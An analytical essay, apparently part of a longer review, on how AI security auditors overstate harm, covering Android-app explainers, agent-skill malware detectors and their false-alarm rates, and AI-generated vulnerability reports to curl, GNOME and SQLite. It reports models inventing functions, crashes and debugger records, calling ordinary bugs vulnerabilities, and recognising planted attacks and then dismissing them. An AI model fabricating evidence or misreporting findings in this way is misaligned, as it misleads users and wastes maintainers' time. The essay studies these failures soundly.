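In *What's Done Is Not What's Claimed*, Yue, Chen and colleagues present InconPreter, which explains Android apps to ordinary users and comes closest to turning permissions directly into harms. It uses static analysis to find functions whose names don't match the words on the screen, such as a function that takes a picture when the user presses a button labelled "fix your location". It then looks up the permissions these functions require and gives them to GPT-4, along with the app's category and the text on the screen.

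GPT-4 works from sensitive words with little context, without access to the code. Its prompt presents mismatches between what apps claim and what they do as a threat to users' data, then has it judge which operations are necessary and which are risky. These conditions are likely to encourage overstatement, although Yue and colleagues did not test whether any of them causes it.

InconPreter's headline accuracy of 94.56% measures how many known behaviours it identified in malicious apps, not whether the harms it describes are real. The researchers took 100 known malicious apps and split existing reports on them into 855 behaviours, each matching one permission. InconPreter identified 782. The researchers then excluded 28 of those it missed because the apps lacked the necessary permissions, so the final score was 782 out of 827. The test included no harmless apps. Splitting the reports also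 removed much of what makes a behaviour harmful. For example, "Send GPS to a remote location" became one behaviour for reading the location and another for opening a network connection, so a system could match both without establishing that the app sent the location anywhere.

In a set of 600 apps, the researchers confirmed by hand 94.89% of the mismatches that InconPreter reported. In a more demanding test, three experienced reviewers judged 246 of 465 mismatches from ordinary Google Play apps to be risky. GPT-4 called 251 risky, and the reviewers disagreed with 18 of those. This is a good result, but "risky" meant that the behaviour violated the app's claimed function, not that the app had harmed anyone.

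Yue and colleagues' wording illustrates how security writing links access to harm. Their abstract lists "unauthorized audio recording" among the behaviours they discovered, though they acknowledge in their limitations that the code they extracted may never run. A model trained on such sentences could learn to link access to harm in the same way.

MARS, the system by Yang and colleagues that wrote the report on the music app, uses much more evidence. It combines logs from running apps, user reviews, store records and antivirus results. It forwards a suspected risk only if at least two kinds of evidence support each other, and then looks for similar cases among apps that the store has removed.

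MARS scored 0.838 on whether it assigned the same risk categories as human analysts to 136 apps, and 0.934 on whether it selected the same evidence. Neither score involved checking each sentence of the reports, but 20 security practitioners rated the evidence chains in five sample reports an average of 4.8 out of 5 for correctness.

When Yang and colleagues removed both the filtering of evidence and the comparison with removed apps, false positives rose from 3 to 65. This is fairly direct evidence that requiring corroboration reduces false accusations, at least with the small models they used. But the full system also missed about a quarter of the risks that the analysts had identified. When the researchers ran it on 2,096 unlabelled apps, it flagged 106, and experts confirmed 87 of them.

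A report can correctly label an app as malicious and still describe the wrong harm. For example, a torch app might be malicious because it sends expensive text messages, but the report might say that it eavesdrops. A test that scores only the label would count that report as a success. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that this mistake is common in code review. With a neutral prompt, between 46% and 71% of the models' correct verdicts on vulnerable files came with an explanation that pointed to an unrelated issue.

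### Do readers supply the overstatement?

A defender of these reports could reply that they are accurate. "This app could record you" is true of an app with microphone access and code that uses it. A reader who takes it to mean "this app records you" has inferred an accusation that the report does not contain.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar distinction when they tested TraceRAG. Its reports on harmless apps sometimes warned that code might pose risks, but the researchers counted a report as accusing an app of being malware only if it identified a malicious behaviour and explained how the code carried it out. Readers without technical training may not distinguish between a warning and an accusation.

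Yue and colleagues' survey suggests that statements about what an app can do can be enough to alarm people. Participants rated their concern about various permissions from 1 to 5. Camera access, described as allowing an app to take photos or record videos, scored 4.23, and the lowest-scoring permission, which lets an app keep the phone awake, scored 3.81. However, the survey presented all of these as risks and had no comparison group that read neutral descriptions, so it can't show how much of the concern came from the wording.

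Readers can't be responsible for all of the overstatement, because some of the claims are false, such as the memory error that GPT 5.2 invented and the silent downloads that TraceRAG reported. Blaming readers is more plausible when a sentence says only that an app "could" do something harmful, but readers can reasonably infer more than that from a security report. So many apps have sensitive access that such a sentence barely distinguishes one from another. When a report lists it as a finding, readers have good reason to assume that the auditor found something in this particular app.

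## When a report calls software malicious: measured error rates

ClawHub, a public hub for publishing and installing agent skills, shows users the results of several automated security audits. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, collected the audits of about 85,000 of its skills. Nvidia's skillspector recommended against installing 45.8% of them, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard reported at least one finding of high severity or worse in 28.0%. Unless a very large share of the hub is dangerous, many of these warnings are wrong.

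Researchers have collected both malicious and harmless skills, so they can measure how often such detectors err. Their tests mostly score the verdict on a whole skill, and none counts harm claims inferred from permissions alone. But in many of the false alarms, the detector similarly inferred a malicious purpose from a sensitive operation. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags.

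### Six detectors and 1,477 skills

Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six detectors whose source code is public. Hubs use four of them: skillspector, AI-Infra-Guard, Cisco's skill-scanner and ClawHub's own set of rules. The other two, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, come from the community. Some detectors use only fixed rules, and the researchers ran the rest with up to three language models: Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. Newer models may perform differently.

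The test skills came from seven datasets, two collected from public hubs and five built by researchers. The datasets contain 1,477 skills in total, of which 886 are malicious and 591 harmless. The total in the paper's abstract is 1,147, which looks like a mistake because the results also add up to 1,477. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Language model | Recall | False positive rate |
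|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | None | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | None | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skillspector | None | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillspector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| skillspector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
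| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

The language models helped a great deal. Only one detector without a language model caught well over half of the malicious skills, and it also flagged half of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own rules flagged no harmless skills, but only because they flagged very few skills at all.

Of the six detectors, skill-vetter is the closest to asking a chatbot for an audit. It is a written checklist of instructions for a coding agent to read every file, look for warning signs and judge whether the permissions suit the skill's purpose. With Qwen3.6, it had the best overall score in the study, missing 62 malicious skills and flagging 37 harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, it caught 16 more malicious skills but flagged 145 more harmless ones. Anyone who reads that skill-vetter rejected a skill therefore also needs to know which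 model was used.

The labels used as correct answers were also uncertain. One dataset consisted of 157 public-hub skills that earlier researchers had confirmed as malicious. When Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed them, they judged only 95 to be malicious. They considered 34 harmless and couldn't classify the other 28, because the skill's intent was unclear or it was risky but had a legitimate purpose. They left such ambiguous skills out of the test, but real hubs contain them, and a detector has to give a verdict on each one.

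### What set off the false alarms

To find out why detectors flagged harmless skills, the researchers examined 2,790 findings, up to three from each false alarm. They pooled findings across detectors and models, so one skill could contribute many times.

The largest group, 36% of the findings, concerned access to credentials or to files and settings on the user's machine. Nearly half of these described ordinary use of an online service. For example, a skill called clawcall makes phone calls for the user. A detector blocked it for sending its API key, which works like a password, to the ClawCall service. ClawCall had issued the key, and the skill logs in by sending it back. Another 39% of the group concerned local work such as reading a configuration file. The remaining 14% came from descriptions, placeholders and chance matches with words that suggest credentials.

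*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake by the researchers' own detection system, which examined research-lookup, a harmless skill that sends questions to an online AI service. One finding was "data exfiltration", meaning data theft, because the skill read an API key and sent it to an external server. The quoted code did do this, but the server belonged to the service that the key was for. Another finding in the same report was that running the skill had produced no evidence of malware, yet the final verdict was "malware", with a score of 92.

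This is much like concluding that an app is eavesdropping because it has permission to use the microphone. The quoted code is real, but the finding includes no reason to think that the recipient shouldn't have the data.

Another 19% of the findings that Yang, Ying and colleagues examined concerned code that an attacker might exploit, such as code that runs system commands. In 54% of these, the code used only local input, such as the user's own files. In 45%, the detector had misread the code or text, for instance by treating an example in the documentation as something the skill would run. An attacker's input could have reached the risky operation in only about 1% of these findings, and that would make the skill vulnerable rather than malicious.

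A further 12% concerned a mismatch between what a skill claimed and what it did. Many of these mismatches were real, but they involved problems like exaggerated features and unnecessarily broad permissions. In 6% of the findings, the detector could not inspect part of the skill and counted this against the skill. In another 3%, the model flagged content for violating the model's own safety policy. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged a trading skill for lacking risk warnings.

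Many of these findings, such as those about broad permissions or uninspected files, would have been reasonable in a report with a different conclusion. The mistake was treating them as evidence that the software's author meant to harm the user.

### Models that add findings and models that review them

Detectors that combine rules with a language model differ in what they let the model do. In skill-scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity, but it can't remove anything the rules have flagged. If a rule mistakes a harmless login for theft, the false alarm stays even if the model recognizes that the code is harmless. Adding Qwen3.6 raised recall from 36.1% to 95.1%, but it couldn't lower the false positive rate, which rose from 12.0% to 17.8%.

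In the other arrangement, which skillspector uses, the model adds findings and then reviews the whole list, discarding those it can't confirm. This allows it to correct the rules' mistakes, but whether it does so depends on the model. The false positive rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0% with Qwen3.6 and to 10.3% with DeepSeek-V4, but rose to 22.2% with GPT-5.4 because that model added more false alarms than it removed.

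*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model even more narrowly. Rules flag suspicious passages, and the model then decides whether each flagged skill is malicious. Skills with no flagged passages pass without model review. On a benchmark of 1,500 harmless and 150 malicious skills, the rules alone flagged 406 harmless ones. When GPT-5.4-mini reviewed the matches, that number fell to 17 on average. Recall also fell, from 90.0% to 76.9%, because the model cleared about 20 malicious skills that the rules had caught.

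Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hub may accept it to avoid annoying hundreds of honest developers. Someone about to give a skill access to a company's passwords may prefer to review 406 false alarms.

Lowering the threshold for blocking still involves this trade-off, because harmless and malicious skills often produce the same findings. In the tests by Yang, Ying and colleagues, skillscan-security reported undeclared network access in 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones. Its designers graded this finding as medium severity, which is too low to block a skill by itself. If they raised the grade, the detector would catch more attacks but also block more than a quarter of harmless skills for this reason alone.

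Differing thresholds also make published results hard to compare. In the SkillGate paper, Yang, Fu and colleagues tested skill-scanner with a language model and found a recall of 18.0%. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran the same version on a sample from what appears to be the same benchmark and found a recall of at least 97% with every model. The SkillGate test used a smaller model and counted only findings graded critical, while the other test also counted those graded high. The two teams may also have supplied the skills' files differently.

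### Threats that models recognised and then dismissed

Besides raising false alarms, the models also missed malicious skills. Yang, Ying and colleagues examined these misses and found that the model had often noticed the attack. In 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses, counting each model's results separately, the agent identified the malicious content but didn't reject the skill. AI-Infra-Guard raised and then dropped a relevant finding in 324 of its 412 misses.

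The models that let these skills through classified some of the attacks as harmless, outside the scope of a security audit, or a problem with the quality of the skill's output. In 19 cases, skill-vetter recommended installing the skill once the user had removed the dangerous part. That may be sensible advice for a careful reader, but someone who looked only at the verdict would have installed the skill with the dangerous part still in it. Other detectors reported the problem but rated its severity too low to block the skill.

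A model can therefore overstate a threat or miss an attack in the same way, by finding a relevant fact and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. This is a reason to read the findings even when the verdict is reassuring. It also makes it risky to reduce false alarms by telling a model to be less suspicious. In the code-review experiments by Alexopoulos and colleagues, reassuring prompts suppressed real findings along with false ones.

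### A prompt that asks for evidence

A more specific prompt may do better. Yang, Ying and colleagues added two sets of instructions to skill-vetter's checklist. The first set defined the evidence needed for an accusation. For instance, intended authentication didn't count as theft, and the model had to identify an unauthorised recipient or purpose before claiming theft. A vulnerability alone was not enough to reject a skill, and if a file was missing, the model had to report the gap without inventing what the file did. The second set barred the model from excusing an attack it had already identified.

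The researchers tested the new checklist on skills they hadn't used to write it, running each version three times. They drew 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills from each of two benchmarks from the earlier analysis, MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench. They also used 154 malicious and 112 harmless skills from a new benchmark, SkillSafetyBench. The table gives the average number of mistakes before and after the change.

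| Benchmark | Model | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | GPT-5.4 | 66.3 → 8.7 | 10.7 → 6.3 |
| MalSkillBench | Qwen3.6 | 12.7 → 7.7 | 22.7 → 19.7 |
| SkillTrustBench | GPT-5.4 | 53.0 → 15.0 | 1.3 → 2.0 |
| SkillSafetyBench | GPT-5.4 | 7.7 → 1.7 | 52.3 → 32.3 |
| SkillSafetyBench | Qwen3.6 | 1.7 → 0.7 | 109.3 → 114.3 |

GPT-5.4's false positive rate on MalSkillBench fell from 44% to 6%, and the model also missed fewer attacks. This is good evidence that many of its false alarms came from a poor standard of proof rather than an inability to understand the code. It also shows that false alarms can be reduced without lowering recall.

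On MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench, the gains were smaller for models that had already raised few false alarms. On SkillSafetyBench, DeepSeek-V4 had raised almost no false alarms, but its missed attacks fell from 103.0 to 65.3. Qwen3.6, however, missed about 7 in 10 of that benchmark's malicious skills before the prompt change and slightly more afterwards. The researchers added both sets of instructions together, so the test can't separate their effects.

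### The same audit, run again

Language models generate text partly at random, so a second audit of the same skill can reach a different verdict. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran four detectors three times each with Qwen3.6 on the same settings. The next table shows how many skills received different verdicts across runs in two of the datasets. One is the set of 157 skills from public hubs, after the researchers corrected its labels and removed the ambiguous cases. The other, OASB, is a set built for testing.

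| Detector | Verdict changed, public hubs | Verdict changed, OASB |
|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 16.3% | 1.2% |
| skill-vetter | 33.3% | 2.5% |
| skillspector | 57.4% | 34.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% | 11.2% |

AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on nearly two thirds of the skills from public hubs. Most of this instability did not show in the detectors' overall scores. A detector that wrongly flags one skill today and a different one tomorrow has the same error rate on both days, so a stable average is little help to someone deciding whether to install a particular skill.

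The public-hub skills were probably harder to judge because the harmless ones looked malicious. Earlier researchers had classified them as such. Attacks in the constructed datasets stand out more clearly from the harmless skills. If that explanation is right, verdicts are least stable on borderline cases, where readers most need help.

Yang, Fu and colleagues saw similar variation in SkillGate, which raised 7, 24 and 20 false alarms in three runs on the same 1,500 harmless skills. About seven skills were flagged every time. The runs spanned three weeks, and the researchers note that the model's provider may have updated it in between. Repeating an audit is therefore a simple way to find verdicts that depend on chance. Agreement between runs is limited evidence that a verdict is correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time, as SkillGate did with those seven or so skills.

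### Smaller tests with very different results

Other studies have reported false positive rates from zero to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from how many harmless skills each study used, how it chose them, and what it counted as an error.

In a test by Truong-Le and colleagues on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, adding a language model made Cisco's skill-scanner less accurate. Without the model, the scanner flagged 33 of the harmless skills and caught 91% of the malicious ones. With Qwen3 8B, a small model that can run on a personal computer, it flagged 40 of the harmless skills and caught 85% of the malicious ones.

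However, the researchers counted a skill as malicious if it triggered any alert in the version without a model, but used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe in the version with one. The different rules may explain some of the gap, and so may chance, because a gap of seven skills out of 60 isn't large. The result is a reason not to assume that adding a model will reduce false alarms, but it doesn't establish that small models cause more.

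A more controlled comparison in the same paper provides evidence that running the software helps. The researchers' own system, which used larger models, flagged 21 of the 60 harmless skills and caught 54 of the 80 malicious ones when it had only the text and code. When it also had records of an agent trying out each skill in an isolated environment, it flagged 5 harmless skills and caught 63 malicious ones. Some of the improvement may have come from a second opinion rather than from the observed behaviour, because the agent was itself a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, and its notes formed part of the record.

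*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to audit 130 skills that another benchmark had classified as normal. The audit produced 87 findings in 45 of the skills. SkillSecurer looks for vulnerabilities as well as attacks, so this is a false alarm rate of about 35% only if every flagged skill is counted as being called malicious. Three reviewers examined each finding, and a majority confirmed 74 as real weaknesses and rejected 13. None of the findings looked like deliberate malice.

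The same output can therefore have an error rate of 35% or 15%, depending on whether it is read as an accusation against the author or a warning about a flaw. Reviewers disagreed over 35 of the 87 findings, so even the lower figure depends on judgement. They often rejected findings about choices that depend on context, such as deleting files when the user asks.

The most impressive result comes from a test with only 22 harmless skills. In *SkillVetBench*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report that a language model flagged none of them and caught all 78 malicious skills. They acknowledge that with so few harmless skills, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 15%. The paper also gives the system's precision, the share of its flags that were right, as 0.96, which is inconsistent with having no false alarms. Precision would then be 1.00, whereas three false alarms would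 give 0.96.

The harmless skills were probably easy ones as well. The companion paper, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), defines them as skills with none of the indicators in its seven categories of vulnerability. Harmless skills that run system commands or handle credentials would be a much better test, because those operations set off false alarms elsewhere.

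The next table compares these results. Its last column gives a 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the count if the skills were a random sample of harmless skills.

| Detector and model | Harmless skills tested | Flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 589 | 37 (6.3%) | 5–9% |
| skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | 591 | 105 (17.8%) | 15–21% |
| SkillSecurer, Claude Sonnet 5 | 130 | 45 (34.6%) | 27–43% |
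| skill-scanner, no model | 60 | 33 (55.0%) | 42–67% |
| skill-scanner, Qwen3 8B | 60 | 40 (66.7%) | 54–77% |
| SkillVetBench | 22 | 0 (0%) | 0–15% |

Sample size explains why the SkillVetBench result is compatible with skill-vetter's 6.3% flag rate. Skill-scanner flagged 17.8% of harmless skills in one study and 66.7% in another, and the intervals for those rates are too far apart for sample size to explain the difference. The two studies used different skills, models and rules for counting a flag.

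The choice of model could alter a result as much as the choice of detector. When Hossain and colleagues compared four models as judges on their labelled skills, the share flagged ranged from 35% to 95%. Mecca and colleagues gave eight models the same instructions and the same 165 skills, each containing a planted attack. Gemini 3.6 Flash reported 28 findings besides the planted attacks, while GPT-oss 120B reported 214, most of which the researchers considered unsupported or invented.

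Their test also found malicious skills that were flagged for the wrong reason. With Claude Sonnet 5, skill-scanner flagged all 165 skills, but it identified the planted attack in only about 79% of them and reported something else in the rest.

### How many of the flags are right

A person who receives a warning usually wants to know how likely it is to be right. Neither recall nor the false positive rate answers this, because the answer also depends on how common malicious skills are. If r is the recall, f the false positive rate and p the share of all skills that are malicious, then:

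share of flags that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all skills that the detector correctly flags as malicious, and the denominator adds the share it wrongly flags.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, estimate p by searching 98,380 skills from two public registries, of which they confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious. If skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 audited all of these skills with the error rates it had in the tests by Yang, Ying and colleagues, it would catch about 149 of the malicious ones. It would also flag 17.8% of the 98,223 others, or about 17,480, so only about 0.8% of its flags would be right. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would raise 146 correct flags and about 6,190 false ones, so about 2.3% would be right.

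A flag from skill-scanner would still multiply the odds that a skill is malicious by about 5 (0.951 divided by 0.178), and one from skill-vetter by about 15. An Android permission labelled dangerous multiplies the odds that an app is malicious by only about 1.6. But when fewer than 1 in 600 skills are malicious, even a skill flagged by skill-vetter is very probably harmless.

The estimate of p is a lower bound, because Liu and colleagues could count only the malicious skills they found. They first used rules and a language model to search for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates, and they never ran the other 94,093 skills. They ran each candidate for no more than 60 seconds at a time and reviewed by hand the 762 that did something suspicious. The 157 therefore exclude any malicious skill that matched no pattern or did nothing suspicious while they were watching. Snyk's *Technical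 Report* (2026) on agent skills has a similar gap. It lists 76 confirmed malicious skills, but the researchers reported that they lacked the time to review everything their detectors had flagged.

The count of 157 could also be too high, because the later review agreed on only 95 of them. Using 95 would lower the shares of correct flags to about 0.5% and 1.4%.

The prevalence also changes quickly when attackers are active. A single actor was responsible for more than half of the 157 skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) similarly found that most of the malicious skills collected from ClawHub came from a few large campaigns. In February 2026, researchers found 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub, which Yang, Fu and colleagues put at about 20% of the skills listed there. Hossain and colleagues put the ecosystem at more than 60,000 skills, which would make the same packages less than 2% of the total.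 The table shows how much prevalence matters.

| Share of skills that are malicious | skill-scanner flags that are right | skill-vetter flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 9.8% | 23% |
| 20% | 57% | 79% |

The same warning about a skill is far more credible when the skill comes from a hub under attack than when it comes from a quiet one.

The false positive rate may also differ outside the tests. Yang, Ying and colleagues left out skills with unclear intent and risky skills with a legitimate purpose. Detectors probably flag these more often than plainly harmless ones, which would make the rate higher in practice. But some of the harmless skills in the tests looked unusually suspicious, which would make it lower.

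The ClawHub audits suggest that skillspector, at least, flags harmless skills much more often in practice than in the tests. It flagged between 7.0% and 22.2% of harmless skills in the tests, but advised against installing 45.8% of all skills on ClawHub. If 2% of the ClawHub skills were malicious and it caught every one, fewer than 1 in 20 of its warnings would be right.

Two field studies give more direct evidence, because people reviewed the skills that a detector had flagged. Liu and colleagues followed up their 4,287 candidates and confirmed 3.7% as malicious, close to the calculated rate. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a far more precise detector, which combines a language model with fixed rules about how the parts of a skill fit together. It flagged 620 skills in the Wild-Skills-150K collection, and two of the researchers who built the detector confirmed 400 of them (65%) as malicious.

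The calculation can explain this result too. If the collection contains about 150,000 skills, as its name suggests, the 220 false alarms give a false positive rate of roughly 0.15%, more than 40 times lower than that of skill-vetter with Qwen3.6. The study doesn't establish how many malicious skills the detector missed in that collection. But it shows that even when malicious skills are rare, most of the skills a detector flags can be malicious if it flags very few, as this one did (about 1 in 240).

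## When a report calls software vulnerable: what maintainers found

A claim that software is vulnerable can be checked with its maintainers, the people who look after the project. They usually want the software to be safe and know it better than anyone, whereas the maker of a suspicious app can't be trusted to say whether it is malicious. Maintainers try to reproduce the reported problem and decide whether an attacker could use it. Some publish their verdicts, so outsiders can see how often reported vulnerabilities are real.

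Maintainers' verdicts concern flaws in code, not harms inferred from permissions. Maintainers also aren't perfectly neutral, because every vulnerability they accept creates more work for them. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports for years.

### Invented crashes

The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne in 2019. Stenberg (2026) reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the program confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. In most years of the program, somewhat more than 15% of reports identified a real vulnerability, so most were wrong or overstated even before language models became a problem. In 2025, the share that identified a real vulnerability fell below 5%.

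Language models were one cause of the low share of genuine reports. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports written by a model. If 5% were genuine, the other three quarters were neither genuine nor slop. Stenberg suspected that models had misled many of those reporters too, but he couldn't tell which. He later suggested that researchers might also have already found most of the easy flaws.

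The slop could look very convincing. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe a report about a crash caused by a faulty function. The report included a record of the crash being examined in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, and listed the contents of the processor's registers. The function did not exist, and the crash, the record and the register contents were all made up.

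Other projects had the same problem. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes Seth Larson, who works on Python's security, saying that such reports look potentially legitimate at first glance and so take time to refute.

When the curl project ended its bug bounty in January 2026, it also moved its security reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It found GitHub's system inadequate and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, but did not bring back rewards.

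### Real bugs with the wrong label

Reports were much better from March onwards. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that about 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, as before the decline. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use. Among the reports that weren't confirmed as vulnerabilities, more identified a real bug, though not one that an attacker could use.

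When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The change in tooling probably explains much of the improvement, but curl had also just stopped paying for reports. Stenberg had noted in a post announcing the return to HackerOne that the flow of reports had fallen substantially since the bounty ended.

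GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, provides some evidence that payment affects the quality of reports. It ran a bounty for three of its software libraries from June 2024 to February 2026. People submitted 298 reports, of which GNOME accepted 71, closed 30 as duplicates and rejected 197 (Catanzaro, 2026, *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*). Michael Catanzaro, who reviewed them, says that reports from people who don't expect payment are generally much better. But GNOME's bounty closed just as the tools were improving, so neither project can cleanly separate the effect of payment from the effect of better tools.

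Although the reports contained fewer inventions, they still tended to describe what the team considered "just bugs", or places where the documentation was unclear, rather than vulnerabilities. In his weekly email of 11 April, Stenberg wrote that seven reports had arrived that week and the team had confirmed one. Telling a bug from a vulnerability takes judgement, even for Stenberg, who has worked on the code for nearly thirty years. In the next week's email, he wrote that he had confirmed another vulnerability, then changed his mind and called it a bug.

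### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos

In May, the curl team received an audit by Mythos, an Anthropic model. Anthropic had initially given only selected organisations access because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. Someone with access had run it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The audit listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

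After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one of the five as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, so the team counted them as false positives.

According to the audit's notes, the model checked every candidate against the source code before recording it. This could confirm what the code did, but whether the behaviour was a flaw depended partly on what the documentation led programmers to expect. A "confirmed" finding was therefore much less certain to be a flaw than a reader would assume.

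The audit also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. This suggests that the model was better at finding bugs than at judging whether they were security problems, but five claims are too few to give a useful error rate.

### Forty-five claims in one email

At the end of October, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, the project received an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts, which the table compares with their verdicts on the Mythos audit and on other reports from earlier in 2026.

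| Source of the claims | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, 5 claims | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, 45 claims | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |
| Other reports in 2026 | 15–16% | About 43% | The rest |

Three of the four claims in the last column of the OSS Scanner row were not bugs. In the fourth, curl's method was already correct, and the recommended replacement would have created the vulnerability described in the claim.

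Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". With only 45 claims, the 11% confirmation rate isn't clearly worse than the usual 15–16%. But the share of ordinary bugs was nearly twice the usual one, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The scanner did find a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases. It rated 44 of its findings low severity and one medium, so it didn't present small flaws as emergencies. For most findings, the maintainers and the scanner disagreed only about whether the problem was a low-severity vulnerability or not a vulnerability at all. The email's subject line alone would have alarmed a reader much more than the severity ratings.

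The curl project had also raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, and now treats more of the improbable cases as ordinary bugs. It might have accepted some of the 36 a year earlier, so part of the apparent overstatement may come from the stricter standard.

Even with these allowances, the typical error had changed since 2025. Models had largely stopped inventing functions and crashes in reports to curl, but they still called bugs vulnerabilities. One likely reason is that reports now often include a proof of concept. A working test can't reproduce an invented crash, but it can reproduce a real bug even if no attacker could gain anything from it. Stenberg says many of the demonstrations rely on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

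Ignoring the scanner would still have been a mistake. In September, before curl joined the service, Luna Tong at Anthropic had used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours, rated it high severity, the project's first since 2023, and brought forward the next release to fix it. The maintainers thought a successful attack was unlikely because it required a particular upload size and memory arrangement, but Stenberg called the flaw one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

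### Whether other projects saw the same

Stenberg asked other open-source developers on the social network Mastodon whether the reports they received had changed in the same way. People from more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said yes. He calls the poll unscientific, and developers with the same experience were probably more likely to answer. The replies are good evidence that the trend reached well beyond curl, but they can't show how many projects it affected.

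The earlier wave of slop seems to have affected curl more than similar projects. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Over four quarters, reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to the others stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Curl's figure for 2025, when only 5% of reports were genuine, therefore may not apply to other projects.

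An AI scan of GNOME's code also labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, hired AISLE Research to run the scan. According to Catanzaro, it reported 118 vulnerabilities in GLib, a library that much of GNOME relies on. Of these, 46 were bugs in a related component, mostly in its handling of typelibs, files that control how a program calls libraries.

A program has to trust its typelibs completely, since a malicious one could cause harm even if the code that reads it had no bugs. The scanner's claims about typelibs assumed that an attacker might supply one, so Catanzaro counts all 46 as false positives, about 40% of the total, although he wants the bugs fixed. The figure may change, because the list contains duplicates and Red Hat hasn't finished checking the rest.

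Nearly all the false positives came from a single misunderstanding of the threat model, repeated in dozens of findings. A reader who only counts the findings will therefore greatly overestimate the evidence of danger. Once a maintainer spots the shared mistake, they can reclassify most of the false positives together.

Accurate reports can also waste maintainers' time if they are duplicates. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as calling the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed duplicate reports from different people finding the same bugs with the same tools.

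Surveys of maintainers add limited evidence. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of incoming code changes across all projects were low quality or AI-generated. The estimate was close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors.

But the survey is poor evidence about how often vulnerability reports are wrong, because it covered proposed code changes and its category combines bad contributions with good ones made with AI. Stenberg says that curl hasn't had the same trouble with code changes, partly because automated tests filter out many bad ones before anyone has to read them.

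Stenberg's slides list 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in spring 2026, which a reader of his blog links to Mozilla's use of Mythos. This is strong evidence that AI tools can find real flaws in a large program. But a count of fixed flaws can't show how often the tools are wrong, because it leaves out the claims that Mozilla's developers rejected.

### Invented entries in a public catalogue

Fabricated reports still appear in some places. In late July 2026, months after curl had stopped receiving slop reports, someone published dozens of vulnerability advisories in a new GitHub repository. Most concerned SQLite, a widely used database program, and many had CVE numbers, which identify entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

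Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 advisories from the repository's owner and found that 54 were completely fabricated. The other described a real bug, but its catalogue details were unverified.

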